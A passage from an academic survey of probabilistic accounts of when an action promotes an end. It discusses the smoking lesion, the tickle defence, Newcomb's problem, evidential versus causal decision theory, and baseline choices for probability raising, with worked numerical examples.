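Kolodny's solution is to require a positive probability, given the action, that the action *helps to bring about* the end. The tell fails this test because the punch alone brings about the end. Stegenga (2012), in *Probabilizing the end*, objects that probability then contributes very little to the test. Without the helping clause, the test requires only that P(E|A) be above zero, and a night of whiskey ending in a bar fight would be a means to living past midnight, since the drinker will probably survive. The idea of helping excludes such cases, but Stegenga finds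 it opaque, unlike the clear idea of raising a probability.

Bedke uses his missile case against Kolodny's condition. The electromagnetic pulse has a 0.4 chance of helping and the second interceptor only 0.25, so if the probability of helping measures the strength of a reason, there is more reason to send the pulse. Bedke thinks this is wrong, because the interceptor raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.75, while the pulse raises it only to 0.7.

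The measures disagree because the pulse acts first. In half the cases where it disables the warhead, the first interceptor would have stopped the warhead anyway. The pulse therefore changes the outcome with a probability of only 0.2, which is also how much it raises the chance of success. The second interceptor can help only after the first has missed, so its full 0.25 probability of stopping the warhead adds to the chance of success. Since no common cause links the choice of weapon to the fate of the warhead, conditioning and intervention agree here, and the case bears only on how to measure the strength of a reason. Bedke adds that Kolodny wants "helping" understood broadly. If the term covers the same cases as "making the end more probable", Bedke thinks it is better to speak of probability directly.

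An action can also bring about an end that it made less likely. Ann wants a hole in one, slices her tee shot, and the ball happens to go in. Bedke replies that whether her action made a hole in one less likely depends on how we describe it. Slicing the ball in exactly that way may well have made a hole in one likely, but Ann can't slice it that way at will. She can control whether she slices it somehow or other, but that is much less plausibly the cause.

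### Making it more probable

Bedke's requirement that the action itself make the end more probable also excludes the tell. The boxer is more likely to land a punch because he is throwing one, and the movement of his shoulder doesn't add to that chance. In a note, Bedke suggests that the same might be true of Newcomb's problem, where an agent's tendency to choose one way, rather than the choice itself, raises the probability of the prize.

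Lin (2018), in *Simple Probabilistic Promotion*, says that to promote something is to make it more likely than it was before. Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, take this to require that the action *cause* the increase, and report that Lin confirmed this was the intention.

Whether Lin's condition excludes the tell depends on what kind of probability has to rise. A spectator who sees the shoulder drop should raise her probability of a hit from 0.2 to 0.4, and the drop causes that increase. The condition therefore excludes the tell only if it concerns something like the objective chance of a hit, which had already risen when the boxer decided to punch. Bedke says he has objective probability in mind, though he allows that other kinds may suit other purposes.

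### Does "make" assume what the analysis should explain?

In the boxer's case, asking whether the tell *makes* a hit more probable gives the same answer as the intervention reading. The definition may give this answer because it already relies on the causal idea it was meant to supply.

One of Bedke's own arguments supports the suspicion. Alice has two unrelated ends and must choose between two actions. The first action raises the probability of each end by 0.5. The second raises the probability of the first end by 0.5 and of the second end by 0.99, but it lacks, for the second end, some extra feature that a rival theory requires of a means. Bedke thinks it would be wrong to prefer the first action for that reason, because the ends are what matter and the second action makes them more likely. This is persuasive if the second action produces the 0.99 increase. But if the extra feature is causal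 influence, and the 0.99 is only a difference between conditional probabilities, the action might be merely a symptom of the second end. Alice would then have no reason to choose it for the sake of that end. So the argument works only if "raises" already excludes actions that are merely symptoms of the end.

Stegenga's alternative has a similar problem. He measures how far a reason for the end carries over to the action by the likelihood ratio P(A|E)/P(A|not-E), and counts the action as a means when the ratio is above 1. The boxer's shoulder drops at all 20 moments with a hit and at 30 of the 80 without one. The ratio is 1/0.375, or about 2.7, so the tell would count as a means. Stegenga prevents this by taking the frequencies from a population that is uniform in every *other* means to the end. At the moments when the boxer punches, his shoulder drops before every hit and every miss, so the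 ratio is 1. This is the right result, but we can pick out those moments only if we already know that punching is a means to landing a punch.

The circularity is a serious problem for anyone hoping to explain means by probability alone. It matters less to someone who takes causation for granted and wants to know how strong a reason is, a question the missile case helps to answer. "Make" also doesn't have to mean exactly "cause", since Bedke also speaks of actions that constitute an end. If someone's end is to spend the evening dancing, dancing the first waltz surely promotes that end, even though the waltz is part of the evening and not a cause of it.

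### The smoking lesion

Nobody would drop a shoulder in the hope of landing a punch, but the smoking lesion is a harder case because the symptom is an ordinary voluntary act. In this thought experiment, contrary to fact, smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion, or in many versions a gene, disposes people to smoke and also gives them cancer. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) describes a version in which an observational study finds more cancer among smokers, and genetic research then traces the whole correlation to the gene. Should someone who enjoys smoking, but cares much more about avoiding cancer, quit?

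Suppose that half the population has the gene, and that 40% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers get cancer. The gene works by producing an urge to smoke, which 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers have. Of the people with the urge, 90% smoke, and so do 10% of those without it. It follows that 74% of smokers carry the gene but only 26% of non-smokers do, so

P(cancer|smokes) = 0.74 × 0.4 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.32

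P(cancer|doesn't smoke) = 0.26 × 0.4 + 0.74 × 0.1 = 0.18

If the end is avoiding cancer, conditioning favours not smoking. But an intervention on smoking does not change the gene, so the risk of cancer is 0.25 whether or not the person smokes. Imaging that holds each person's gene fixed gives the same result. A causal decision theorist therefore advises anyone who enjoys smoking to smoke, while an evidential decision theorist who uses the population figures uncritically advises her not to.

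### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that evidential decision theory doesn't have this consequence. The agent doesn't have to watch herself smoke to find out that she wants to, because she can feel the urge, or "tickle", beforehand. Once she knows about the urge, smoking is no further evidence about the gene:

P(cancer|urge and smokes) = P(cancer|urge and doesn't smoke) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

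If she notices no urge, the risk is 0.16 whether or not she smokes. The urge is bad news, but she already has that news when she chooses, and not smoking won't lower her risk. She can therefore condition on everything she knows, smoke if she enjoys it, and agree with the causal decision theorist. Arif Ahmed is among the more recent defenders of this reply.

Richard Jeffrey used the agent's knowledge of her own decision instead. Under his ratifiability criterion, she should choose an option that still looks best assuming she has decided on it. Suppose that people nearly always do what they decide, and that the gene plays no part when they don't. If she has decided to smoke, her risk is about 0.32 whether or not she then smokes, so smoking still looks better. If she has decided not to smoke, her risk is about 0.18 whatever she then does, so smoking looks better again, and only the decision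 to smoke meets the criterion.

Vassend thinks such replies imitate causal decision theory by conditioning, in effect, on whatever confounds the act and the outcome. The urge isn't a common cause in this example, but it lies on the path from the gene to smoking, so holding it fixed also removes the confounding. An evidentialist could answer that the agent doesn't need a causal graph to justify conditioning on the urge, because she should condition on all her evidence anyway and the urge is part of it.

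This seems a fair answer when she knows about the urge. But Vassend also objects that if theorists on both sides may justify their probabilities in any way they like, the difference between the two theories disappears. He further argues that conditioning on confounders can't rescue evidential decision theory in a different kind of case, where the best act clearly won't influence the desired outcome.

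### When self-knowledge runs out

The tickle defence weakens quickly if the agent is unsure of her own desires. Suppose people are right 80% of the time about whether they have the urge, and this agent thinks she has it. Among people in her position, 97% of those who smoke really have the urge, but only 31% of those who don't smoke do. Her risk of cancer is 0.34 if she smokes and 0.22 if she doesn't. The difference is 12 percentage points, compared with 14 for someone who knows nothing about her urges. Even if people were right 95% of the time, the risks would be 0.34 and 0.28. Smoking is a fairly reliable sign of the urge in this example, so it remains informative unless introspection is almost perfect.

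The defence also fails if the gene affects the choice without going through a desire that the agent can notice. It might weaken her resolve at the last moment, or make the arguments for smoking seem slightly better than they are. Of two people who feel the same urge, the one who smokes would then be more likely to carry the gene. The usual story doesn't say how the gene gets people to smoke, so it doesn't settle whether the defence applies. The forum post *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* argues that the defence doesn't apply to the standard medical version, and is trivial in the versions where it does. The triviality may not trouble an evidentialist, who wants to show that the case never posed a problem for ordinary conditioning. Another post, *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, questions whether the case is a valid counterexample to evidential decision theory.

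Even an agent with poor self-knowledge might doubt that the population figures apply to her. Most of the smokers in the study presumably never thought about the gene when they smoked. If she smokes only after working through the argument above, her smoking may be much weaker evidence of the gene than theirs. But this depends on whether, among people who reason as she does, those who conclude that they should smoke carry the gene more often than those who conclude that they should not. If they do, her conclusion is also a symptom of the gene.

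### How people treat their own choices

Psychologists have studied whether people treat their own choices as symptoms. *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures* (Nichols and Danks, 2007) describes experiments from 2005 in which Steven Sloman and York Hagmayer told participants that an action was correlated with a desirable result. They told some that the action produced the result, and others that a hidden common cause produced both. Participants wanted to act when the action was the cause, but were comparatively indifferent when it wasn't.

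Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions*, proposed that people decide by using a causal model and treating their own choice as an intervention in it. In the first two of their four experiments, participants chose according to the causal structure behind a scenario rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated choices much as they treated interventions.

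These results count against the idea that people choose according to the success rate among everyone who acted the same way, but they don't show that people reject evidential decision theory. A participant who considers an action because an experimenter asked about it has little reason to see it as a symptom of anything, so someone who conditioned on everything she knew might make the same choices.

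Nichols and Danks tested whether people could also choose well when they had to learn the causal structure for themselves. They showed 48 students a series of plants with and without two fertilisers, then let each student pick one fertiliser and paid a dollar if the flower bloomed. When only one fertiliser worked, 45 students chose it. When both worked, 39 chose the stronger. Their stated judgements were less accurate: on a scale from −100 (always prevents blooming) to 100 (always produces it), they gave the useless fertiliser an average of −23 rather than 0. But the two fertilisers were uncorrelated and had no common cause with blooming, so a student who only conditioned on the cases would also have chosen correctly. The experiment therefore shows that people can act on causes they have learned about, but it doesn't test whether they would choose correctly when there is a confounder.

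Saito and Shimazaki (2010), in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, tested Hagmayer and Sloman's theory with a common-cause model. They varied the base rate and asked participants for probabilities given a deliberate choice, an intervention and an observation. The estimates for choices resembled those for interventions, as the theory predicts, but didn't reflect the differences in base rate. If people were calculating P(E|do(A)), their estimates should have depended on how common the shared cause was. In the smoking example, the risk under intervention is 0.25 if half the population has the gene, but only 0.13 if one person in ten does. The participants seem to have understood that choosing an effect doesn't alter its cause, but not to have worked out what that implied for the probability.

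People don't always treat their choices as interventions, either. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, discuss people who act deliberately but then treat the action as something they merely observed, because it supports a diagnosis they would like. A man who worries about his heart might force himself up the stairs without stopping and take this as a sign that he is healthy. Sloman and colleagues proposed that this is possible only when the situation is imprecise enough to allow either view of the action, so the man can reassure himself as long as he stays vague about how hard he was trying. They tested the proposal in four experiments with a dot-tracking task.

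## Newcomb's problem: an end already settled by a prediction

A player stands before two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice, and he put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to one-box. She knows all this, as well as the predictor's accuracy, which Dorst puts at 99% in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*.

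Let the end E be leaving with the million, the action A taking one box, and the baseline taking both. Suppose that half of all players take one box and that the predictor is equally good at spotting both kinds of player. Out of 200 players, we should then expect these results:

| Opaque box | One-boxers | Each leaves with | Two-boxers | Each leaves with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99 | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,001,000 |
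| Empty | 1 | $0 | 99 | $1,000 |
| All | 100 | $990,000 on average | 100 | $11,000 on average |

Conditioning gives P(E|A) = 0.99 and P(E|not-A) = 0.01, so it makes one-boxing look like an excellent way to get the million.

In the obvious causal model, the player's disposition to take one box or two influences both her choice and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the opaque box. The disposition is therefore a confounder, like the gene in the smoking example. Intervening on the choice does not change what is in the box, and 100 of the 200 opaque boxes are full, so P(E|do(A)) and P(E|do(not-A)) are both 0.5.

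Non-backtracking imaging gives the same figures. The 100 one-boxers stay in their own worlds, where 99 of them have the million. Each two-boxer moves to a world in which she takes one box and its contents are unchanged, and one of these 100 has the million there. P(E//A) is therefore 100/200, or 0.5, and imaging on two-boxing also gives 0.5. In *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, Huber proves more generally that in causal models without loops, the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities.

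The 0.5 comes from the even split between the two kinds of player. If the player thought the box was 90% likely to be full, both causal readings would give 0.9 for either choice.

### The million and the extra thousand

On the causal readings, then, one-boxing is not a means to the million, and neither is two-boxing. The case for taking both boxes depends on a second end, getting the thousand in the transparent box. A player who takes both boxes is certain to get it, and a player who takes one is certain not to. In dollars, the evidential and causal expected utilities are

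V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

V(both) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

U(one box) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000

U(both) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 501,000

A causal decision theorist doesn't need to know how likely the box is to be full, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whether it is full or empty. An evidential decision theorist takes one box if P(E|A) exceeds P(E|not-A) by more than 0.001. She would therefore take one box even if the predictor were right only slightly more than 50.05% of the time.

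*Two-boxing is irrational* argues that no aim can justify taking both boxes. A player who has decided to take both expects the opaque box to be empty, so she can't say that she aims for the most money, only that she aims for more than she *would* get by taking one box. According to the article, such an aim justifies an action only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it leads to another aim that we can state without "would". For example, a businessman might want to make more than his rival would have made in his place. If he believes that the rival would have made a million, he has the ordinary aim of making more than a million, which is a reason to turn down an easy $900,000. The two-boxer believes that she would get nothing by taking one box, so her ordinary aim is to get more than nothing. But she can't deny that she will get more than nothing if she takes one box, because all her evidence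 indicates that one-boxers find a million.

A two-boxer could answer that the end "I leave with the thousand from the transparent box" doesn't contain the word "would", and that only taking both boxes achieves it. But she values the thousand only as an addition to whatever else she gets. To count it as an addition, she has to compare her two options while holding the contents of the opaque box fixed, and the one-boxer rejects that comparison. Separating the two ends clarifies the two-boxer's reasoning but is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept the causal reading.

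### "The predictor would have foreseen it"

Before choosing, the player might think in a backtracking counterfactual, "If I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the million would be there." If each two-boxer moves to worlds in which she takes one box and the predictor was as accurate as usual, P(E//A) rises to 0.99. The same method gives 0.01 for taking both boxes, so the similarity reading now agrees with conditioning.

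In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, Horgan (1981) defended one-boxing by using a backtracking reading of the counterfactuals. He preferred this reading because the player is almost certain that the predictor got her choice right. Whatever she does, the actual world will very probably be among the closest worlds on this reading. On the usual reading, she compares the actual outcome with one in which the predictor was wrong, and she is nearly sure that no such outcome will occur.

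Gallow illustrates the two readings with two people on top of a tall building with no safety net below. One says that if the other jumped, he would die. The other replies that he has no death wish, so if he jumped, there would be a net and he would live. Backtracking also fits how an undecided player might naturally talk. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that it would be bizarre for her to say "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,001,000" or "if I took one box, I would get nothing". Yet on Gibbard and Harper's non-backtracking reading, one of these sentences must be true, depending on whether the box is full. The article allows them to stipulate this meaning but doubts that the English sentences have it.

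Lewis's 1979 standards of similarity rule out Horgan's reading. They give great weight to a long, exact match with actual history and little weight to a small, local departure from the laws of nature. Suppose the player takes both boxes and the opaque one is empty. In one possible world, everything matches the actual world until just before she chooses, when a few neurons fire differently. She takes one box and finds nothing. In another, she also takes one box, but the predictor expected this, so the match ends yesterday at the latest. The first world is closer by Lewis's standards. The predictor makes a mistake in it, but his good record isn't a law of nature, and one mistake makes little difference to similarity. If determinism is true, keeping the past fixed requires a small breach of the actual laws, and some philosophers reject such breaches.

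These standards pick out the counterfactuals that track causal dependence, but a one-boxer can accept that and still deny that she should choose by them. The jumper's case doesn't show that she should, either. He should obviously ignore the imaginary net, but he can see that there is no net, so conditioning on what he knows would also lead him not to jump. His case differs from Newcomb's problem, where the player can't see into the opaque box.

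Carlson's *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* (1998) says that philosophers often assume the solution depends on whether the prediction would have been different if the choice had been different. John Martin Fischer challenged this, claiming that a two-boxer could accept these backtracking counterfactuals and still argue that taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains. Carlson argues that Fischer's defence fails.

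### One formula and two events

The tickle defence would let an evidential decision theorist take both boxes if the predictor relied only on an inclination the player can feel. Stern notes in *The Chances of Choices* that the defence fails if the player learns that the predictor also considers whether she will follow her inclination.

Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, proposed a more general way to reach the same choice. They suggested that both sides can rank options by V, the expected utility that uses conditional probabilities, but that they condition on different events. An evidential decision theorist conditions on the act of taking one box, while a causal decision theorist conditions on an intervention that makes the act happen. Meek and Glymour located the dispute in "the causal processes at work in the context of decision making" (quoted in Stern, *Decision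 and Intervention*) rather than in any principle of rational choice.

Their argument adds the intervention to the graph as a cause of the choice that nothing else in the graph influences. It then relies on an axiom of causal modelling, the causal Markov condition. According to this axiom, two variables are probabilistically independent unless one causes the other, they have a common cause, or we have conditioned on something that both of them affect. The intervention affects the choice but has no such link with the contents of the box, so

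P(E|intervention to take one box) = P(E|intervention to take both) = 0.5

The player can therefore choose the option that is evidence for the best outcome, as an evidential decision theorist advises, and still take both boxes.

This works only if she regards her choice as an intervention, and she has little reason to do so given the predictor's record. An intervention would be independent of the prediction, so with even odds he would predict it correctly only half the time. If he is right about 99% of choices, then at most two in every hundred can have been interventions. The player in Leslie's (1991) version has even less reason to think that she is an exception. She has faced the boxes 20,000 times, often choosing as randomly as she could at the last moment, and the predictor has always been right.

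Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends the proposal to "exotic" choices, in which people have evidence about the results of what they are about to do, for example from a crystal ball or a time machine. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, explains the extension with the case of someone who would enjoy smoking. Smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells her that her lungs will blacken. Hitchcock would have her first treat her choice as an intervention and then condition on the oracle's news. Her risk of cancer depends only on the state of her lungs, which she now knows, so smoking makes no further difference to that risk and she may as well smoke. If she conditioned on the news first and then calculated the effect of an intervention, she would be treating blackened lungs as what would happen if she made no choice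 at all.

The extension sometimes gives results that a causal decision theorist should reject. In Nevin Climenhaga's example, a burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door if it is still standing. A crystal ball shows you that your door will be down in the morning. If you don't kick it down yourself, the burglar is probably responsible. If you do, your kick explains the broken door, and the probability of a burglary falls to 1 in 1,000. Conditioning on your intervention therefore favours kicking the door, though the kick has no effect on which house the burglar picks. Stern would repair this by conditioning on an intervention that brings the door down, rather than on its being down. The risk is then 1 in 1,000 whether you kick or not. He leaves open whether kicking the door would be wrong.

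### Is there an intervention, and is it hers?

Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, raises a more basic problem for Meek and Glymour's proposal by arguing that there may be no intervention to condition on. A causal model allows interventions on a variable through error terms, which are influences that the model leaves out and that are independent of the causes it includes. But a 99% accurate predictor's mistakes need not come from random influences on the choice. The player's disposition might fully determine what she does, and the predictor might have only imperfect evidence about that disposition. Then nothing could make her take one box independently of her disposition. She would still have a decision to make, as does a robot whose program determines its choices.

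Schwarz's second objection grants that something sometimes breaks the link between disposition and choice. Suppose that random electrical fluctuations in the player's muscles occasionally make her reach for one box when she was disposed to take both. In the technical sense, these fluctuations are interventions. Meek and Glymour would then have her assess one-boxing by conditioning on a muscle twitch that she doesn't control and that doesn't respond to her beliefs or desires. The twitch has the right probabilistic properties, but it isn't something she does. (A third objection, which Schwarz takes from Stern, concerns agents who are unsure which causal model is correct.)

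Treating do(A) as a kind of supposition rather than an event avoids both problems. We can calculate what would follow if the arrow from disposition to choice were missing, even if nothing could remove it. This keeps the figure of 0.5, but we can no longer claim that both sides use ordinary conditional probabilities and disagree only about which event to condition on.

Stern offers a reply that keeps the claim. An interventionist can say that a choice is genuine only if it is independent of the other causes under consideration, and that standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, if the player's disposition determines what she does, she isn't really choosing, just as someone whose muscles twitch isn't. She can admit that she is probably not making a genuine choice in Newcomb's problem. But advice about how to choose is useful to her only if she is making one,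 so Stern's advice is to set the other possibilities aside and "choose only for your intervening self". He adds the condition that, just before a genuine choice, each option must have the same chance of being chosen. He shows that this would also deal with the objection about uncertain causal models, though he doesn't insist that the condition is true.

The reply is consistent, but it greatly narrows the scope of decision theory. With a 99% accurate predictor, at least 98 players in every 100 would not be making genuine choices, however carefully they deliberated. Schwarz complains that many people study decision theory to program artificial agents, and almost nobody thinks that robots have this kind of freedom. In *IDT again*, he adds that the player should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she decides, so she can hardly think of her decision as an independent influence.

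Schwarz first suggested using Lewis's dependency hypotheses instead of interventions. Here the hypotheses are that the box is full and that it is empty. Lewis's formula also gives 0.5 for the million, and it conditions only on the ordinary act. After talking to Stern, Schwarz concluded that these hypotheses are difficult to treat as two causal models. In a model where the box is certain to be full, the prediction makes no difference to the probability that it is full, but a standard axiom requires every arrow in the graph to make some difference. Lewis's formula still gives the causal answer, but causal models may not be able to provide the hypotheses it needs.

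### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

One-boxers have a simple argument that doesn't depend on any of this. On average, players who take one box leave with $990,000, and those who take both leave with $11,000. Everyone can work out these averages in advance, and two-boxers want money as much as one-boxers do, so the difference isn't just bad luck. According to *Richness and rationality* (2018), the objection is that causal decision theory foreseeably leaves its followers worse off than people who decide differently. If the purpose of choosing rationally is to get what one wants, this looks like strong evidence that the theory is wrong.

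In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells notes that the argument would beg the question if it assumed that a rational act is one with the highest average return among people who do it. That average is V, and causal decision theorists deny that we should maximise V. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, in which the best explanation of why one-boxers get rich is that they choose rationally.

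In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answers for the two-boxers that they "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because their boxes were already empty when they chose. He says the predictor had "pre-rewarded" people who would choose irrationally. The table supports this explanation as the kidney data supported open surgery. Two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, both among players with a full box and among players with an empty one. One-boxers do better overall only because 99 of their 100 boxes were full. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer conclude that the sign of a rational chooser is how much wealth she creates in the long run, not how much she ends up with. By this measure, taking both boxes always does better by $1,000.

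Wells makes the same point with a case in which an observer fills the opaque box only for people he judges to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box and grows rich, while Green, who has green eyes, always takes both and gets only $1,000 each time. Blue's wealth comes from her eyes, and she would be richer still if she took both boxes. According to Wells, filling the box based on a brain scan that detects future one-boxers would be just as unfair as filling it based on eye colour.

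One-boxers can point out that the player in Newcomb's problem, unlike Blue, doesn't know what the predictor found, and her choice is good evidence about it. Blue knows the colour of her eyes, so her choice gives her no evidence about the box, and conditioning also favours taking both boxes in her case, as Wells acknowledges.

Lewis concedes that one-boxers can consistently reject his answer, and he calls the dispute a standoff. He asks whether a predictor could instead reward choices that are irrational by the one-boxers' own standard, by announcing that he will put a million in the box only for players whose choice fails to maximise V. If taking one box were that choice, one-boxers could expect a million, so taking one box would maximise V after all. The same contradiction arises if taking both boxes is the choice that fails. If the options were tied, he would never leave a million, so taking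 both would be better by $1,000 and there would be no tie. A predictor can therefore reward choices that are irrational by the causal standard, but he can reward choices that are irrational by the evidential standard only if he takes the players by surprise.

Wells tries to resolve the standoff with a case in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The player can take the box for free, which gains her $1,000 on average, or pay $3,000 for it, which loses her $2,000 on average. After the coin toss, a perfect predictor forecasts whether she will pay and sets a light. He turns it on if the box contains the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, and off if the box contains the bill and he expects her to pay. Otherwise he tosses another coin to set it. The player can look at the light before deciding whether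 to pay, or spend $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

| Light | Average result given that she pays | Average result given that she takes it free |
|---|---|---|
| On | +$3,000 | +$2,667 |
| Off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If she looks at the light, conditioning favors paying for the box whether the light is on or off. An evidential decision theorist who foresees this will spend $2,000 to avoid looking and then take the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. This time the evidentialist foreseeably ends up poorer, and her opportunities were no worse, because a fair coin filled the box. But her loss comes from trying to prevent a later choice she doesn't want to make. Someone could accept that this is a fault in evidential decision theory and still think that a player with only one choice to make should take one box.

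## Three buttons: what the action is compared with

A player in Newcomb's problem who doesn't take one box takes both, so one-boxing has only one alternative. Most choices offer more than two options, and "not doing A" can then mean several things. *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire* (Behrends and DiPaolo 2011) describes a case in which this matters. Debbie wants something and has three buttons in front of her. She is certain to get it if she presses A or B, and certain not to if she presses C. She presses A, and if she hadn't, she would have pressed B.

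Pressing A seems to promote Debbie's end. Behrends and DiPaolo argue that an action promotes what someone wants if it results in their getting it. They also point out that Debbie has more reason to press A than to press C, so she must have some reason to press A. On a widely held view, she has such a reason only if pressing A promotes something she wants. But if she hadn't pressed A, she would have pressed B and got what she wanted anyway, so pressing A doesn't seem to have made her end any more likely.

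### Supposing that she doesn't press A

Let E be the end that Debbie gets what she wants. On all three readings, E has a probability of 1 if she presses A, but each reading compares this with a different baseline. Suppose that 100 people face the same buttons (the numbers are invented). Ninety know what the buttons do. Of these, 80 press A and 10 press B, and none would ever press C. The other ten have mixed up the labels and press C.

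Conditioning on not-A keeps the 20 people who don't press A. Ten of them press B, so P(E|not-A) is 0.5, and pressing A raises the probability of E by 0.5. If only one person in the hundred had mixed up the labels and ten still pressed B, the rise would be 0.09, although button A works equally well in both cases. So the rise depends on how likely people are to press each of the other buttons. If Debbie is certain to press A, the rise is undefined, because P(not-A) is zero and the formula for conditioning divides by it.

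On the similarity reading, we hold fixed what Debbie knows. In the closest world where she doesn't press A, she presses B, so E is certain either way and pressing A doesn't raise its probability. Imaging applies the same comparison to the whole group. The 80 people who pressed A move to worlds where they press B, and the other 20 stay put, so P(E//not-A) is 0.9. The average rise is 0.1, and it comes entirely from the ten people who pressed C and would have done better with A.

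P(E|do(B)) = 1 and P(E|do(C)) = 0, but P(E|do(not-A)) has no value, because "not A" is the disjunction "B or C", which doesn't specify which button is pressed. Pressing A doesn't raise the probability of E compared with pressing B, but raises it by 1 compared with pressing C. Whether pressing A raises the probability of E therefore has no answer until someone names the alternative.

Behrends and DiPaolo used the case against an account Finlay gave in 2006. They take Finlay to mean that an action promotes an end if it makes the end more likely than it would have been if the agent hadn't acted that way. Others write this condition as P(E|A) > P(E|not-A). Sharadin and Dellsén note that Debbie's case is then a counterexample only if "she would have pressed B" implies that P(B|not-A) is 1. This implication fails in the invented group. All 80 people who pressed A would otherwise have pressed B,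 but P(B|not-A) is only 0.5, because half of those who actually avoid A have mixed up the labels. Someone who knew that Debbie understood the buttons could condition on that too. P(B|not-A) would then be 1, and there would be no rise under either conditioning or the similarity reading.

### Choosing a baseline

In a later paper, *Probabilistic promotion revisited* (2016), Behrends and DiPaolo call the choice of comparison the Baseline Question and separate it from the question of what kind of probability has to rise. The second question has its own difficulties. For example, if the world is deterministic, then on some views all objective chances are 0 or 1, and no action can raise any of them.

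Philosophers have proposed many baselines, and they give very different results for Debbie. The table is based on the invented group and on the assumption that she would not get what she wants if she did nothing.

| Baseline | Probability of E | Rise from pressing A |
|---|---|---|
| What she would otherwise have done | 1 | 0 |
| The probability before she acts | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The average of the other two buttons | 0.5 | 0.5 |
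| Doing nothing | 0 | 1 |
| The worst she could do | 0 | 1 |

A defender of Finlay's baseline might say that Debbie's real action was "pressing A or B", so pressing B wouldn't have been acting otherwise. Behrends and DiPaolo answer that we can give her a small extra reason to prefer A, so that she intends to press A in particular. Bedke objects instead that the baseline changes from one option to the next. In his example, he has a 0.75 chance of finishing a paper if he stays home, the same chance if he goes to the coffee shop, and a 0.25 chance if he goes to the cinema. He will go to the coffee shop. If he didn't, he would go to the cinema, so going to the coffee shop counts as an excellent means. But if he didn't stay home, he would go to the coffee shop, so staying home doesn't count as a means at all.

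Schroeder's baseline, the probability of the end if the agent does nothing, gives the expected answer for Debbie but fails in other cases. Julie can press a button that guarantees what she wants, but unknown to her, a man called Black will make sure she gets it if she doesn't press it. Behrends and DiPaolo find it implausible that Black's mere presence stops her from promoting her end by pressing the button. In another of their cases, Austin will get what he wants only if he does nothing. Doing nothing can't make an end more likely than doing nothing does, so on Schroeder's account Austin has no reason to do nothing. Elson, in *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability*, calls this the "sticky baseline" problem, in which an action that merely stays at the baseline never counts as promoting anything, however good it is.

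Fischer (2017), in *On Promoting the Dead Certain*, does not accept the verdict about Julie. He imagines that he wants to read a letter today, and that his wife will bring it in if he doesn't fetch it. Fetching it changes how the letter reaches him but not whether he reads it, and Fischer thinks that only a difference to whether he reads it can give him a reason. He also doubts that our intuitions can distinguish causing an end from making it more likely in such artificial cases, because the two usually go together. His reply is convincing about the letter and Julie, but less so about Debbie, because one of her options would have lost her what she wanted.

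Lin's baseline is the probability of the end before the action. Sharadin and Dellsén object with the example of Bertie, who wants to finish a marathon.

| Training | Probability that Bertie chooses it | Probability that he then finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Sporadic | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| None | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Before Bertie chooses, his probability of finishing is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 0.856. If he starts training sporadically, it falls to 0.2. On Lin's account, sporadic training therefore makes his end less likely, although it makes finishing 200 times as likely as no training does. The baseline is high only because he will probably train regularly. Lin acknowledges this problem and is willing to accept the result.

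Lin argues that Debbie's case is underdescribed. If there was some chance that she would press C, pressing A raised the probability of her end. If there was none, her end was already certain and she didn't promote it. Elson thinks this wrongly makes her reasons depend on how likely she already is to press A. Suppose the only buttons are A and C. If Debbie is 99% likely to press A, she has a reason to press it, but if she is 100% likely to, she has no reason. We then couldn't explain why she was certain to press A by saying that she had a reason to.

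Coates also discusses Debbie's case in *An Actual-Sequence Theory of Promotion*. According to Sharadin and Dellsén, his baseline consists of the facts that contribute to the end's "antecedent intrinsic likelihood". Behrends and DiPaolo reject this baseline, along with Finlay's and Schroeder's.

Averaging over the options removes the influence of the agent's habits, but the result depends on how we count the options. The average for Debbie's two other buttons is 0.5, but it falls to 0.33 if doing nothing counts as a third alternative. In Elson's example, Rhys can buy any number of the 500 tickets in a raffle. His average chance of winning is 0.5, so buying ten tickets wouldn't promote his winning. Bedke adds that an average gives too much weight to the best options. Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance of finishing a paper at the park, 0.25 at the cinema and 0.75 at home. The park equals the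 average of the other two, so going there is not a means to finishing the paper. If the chance at home drops to 0.74, going to the park becomes a means, though the chance of finishing there hasn't changed.

### The worst option, or a named one

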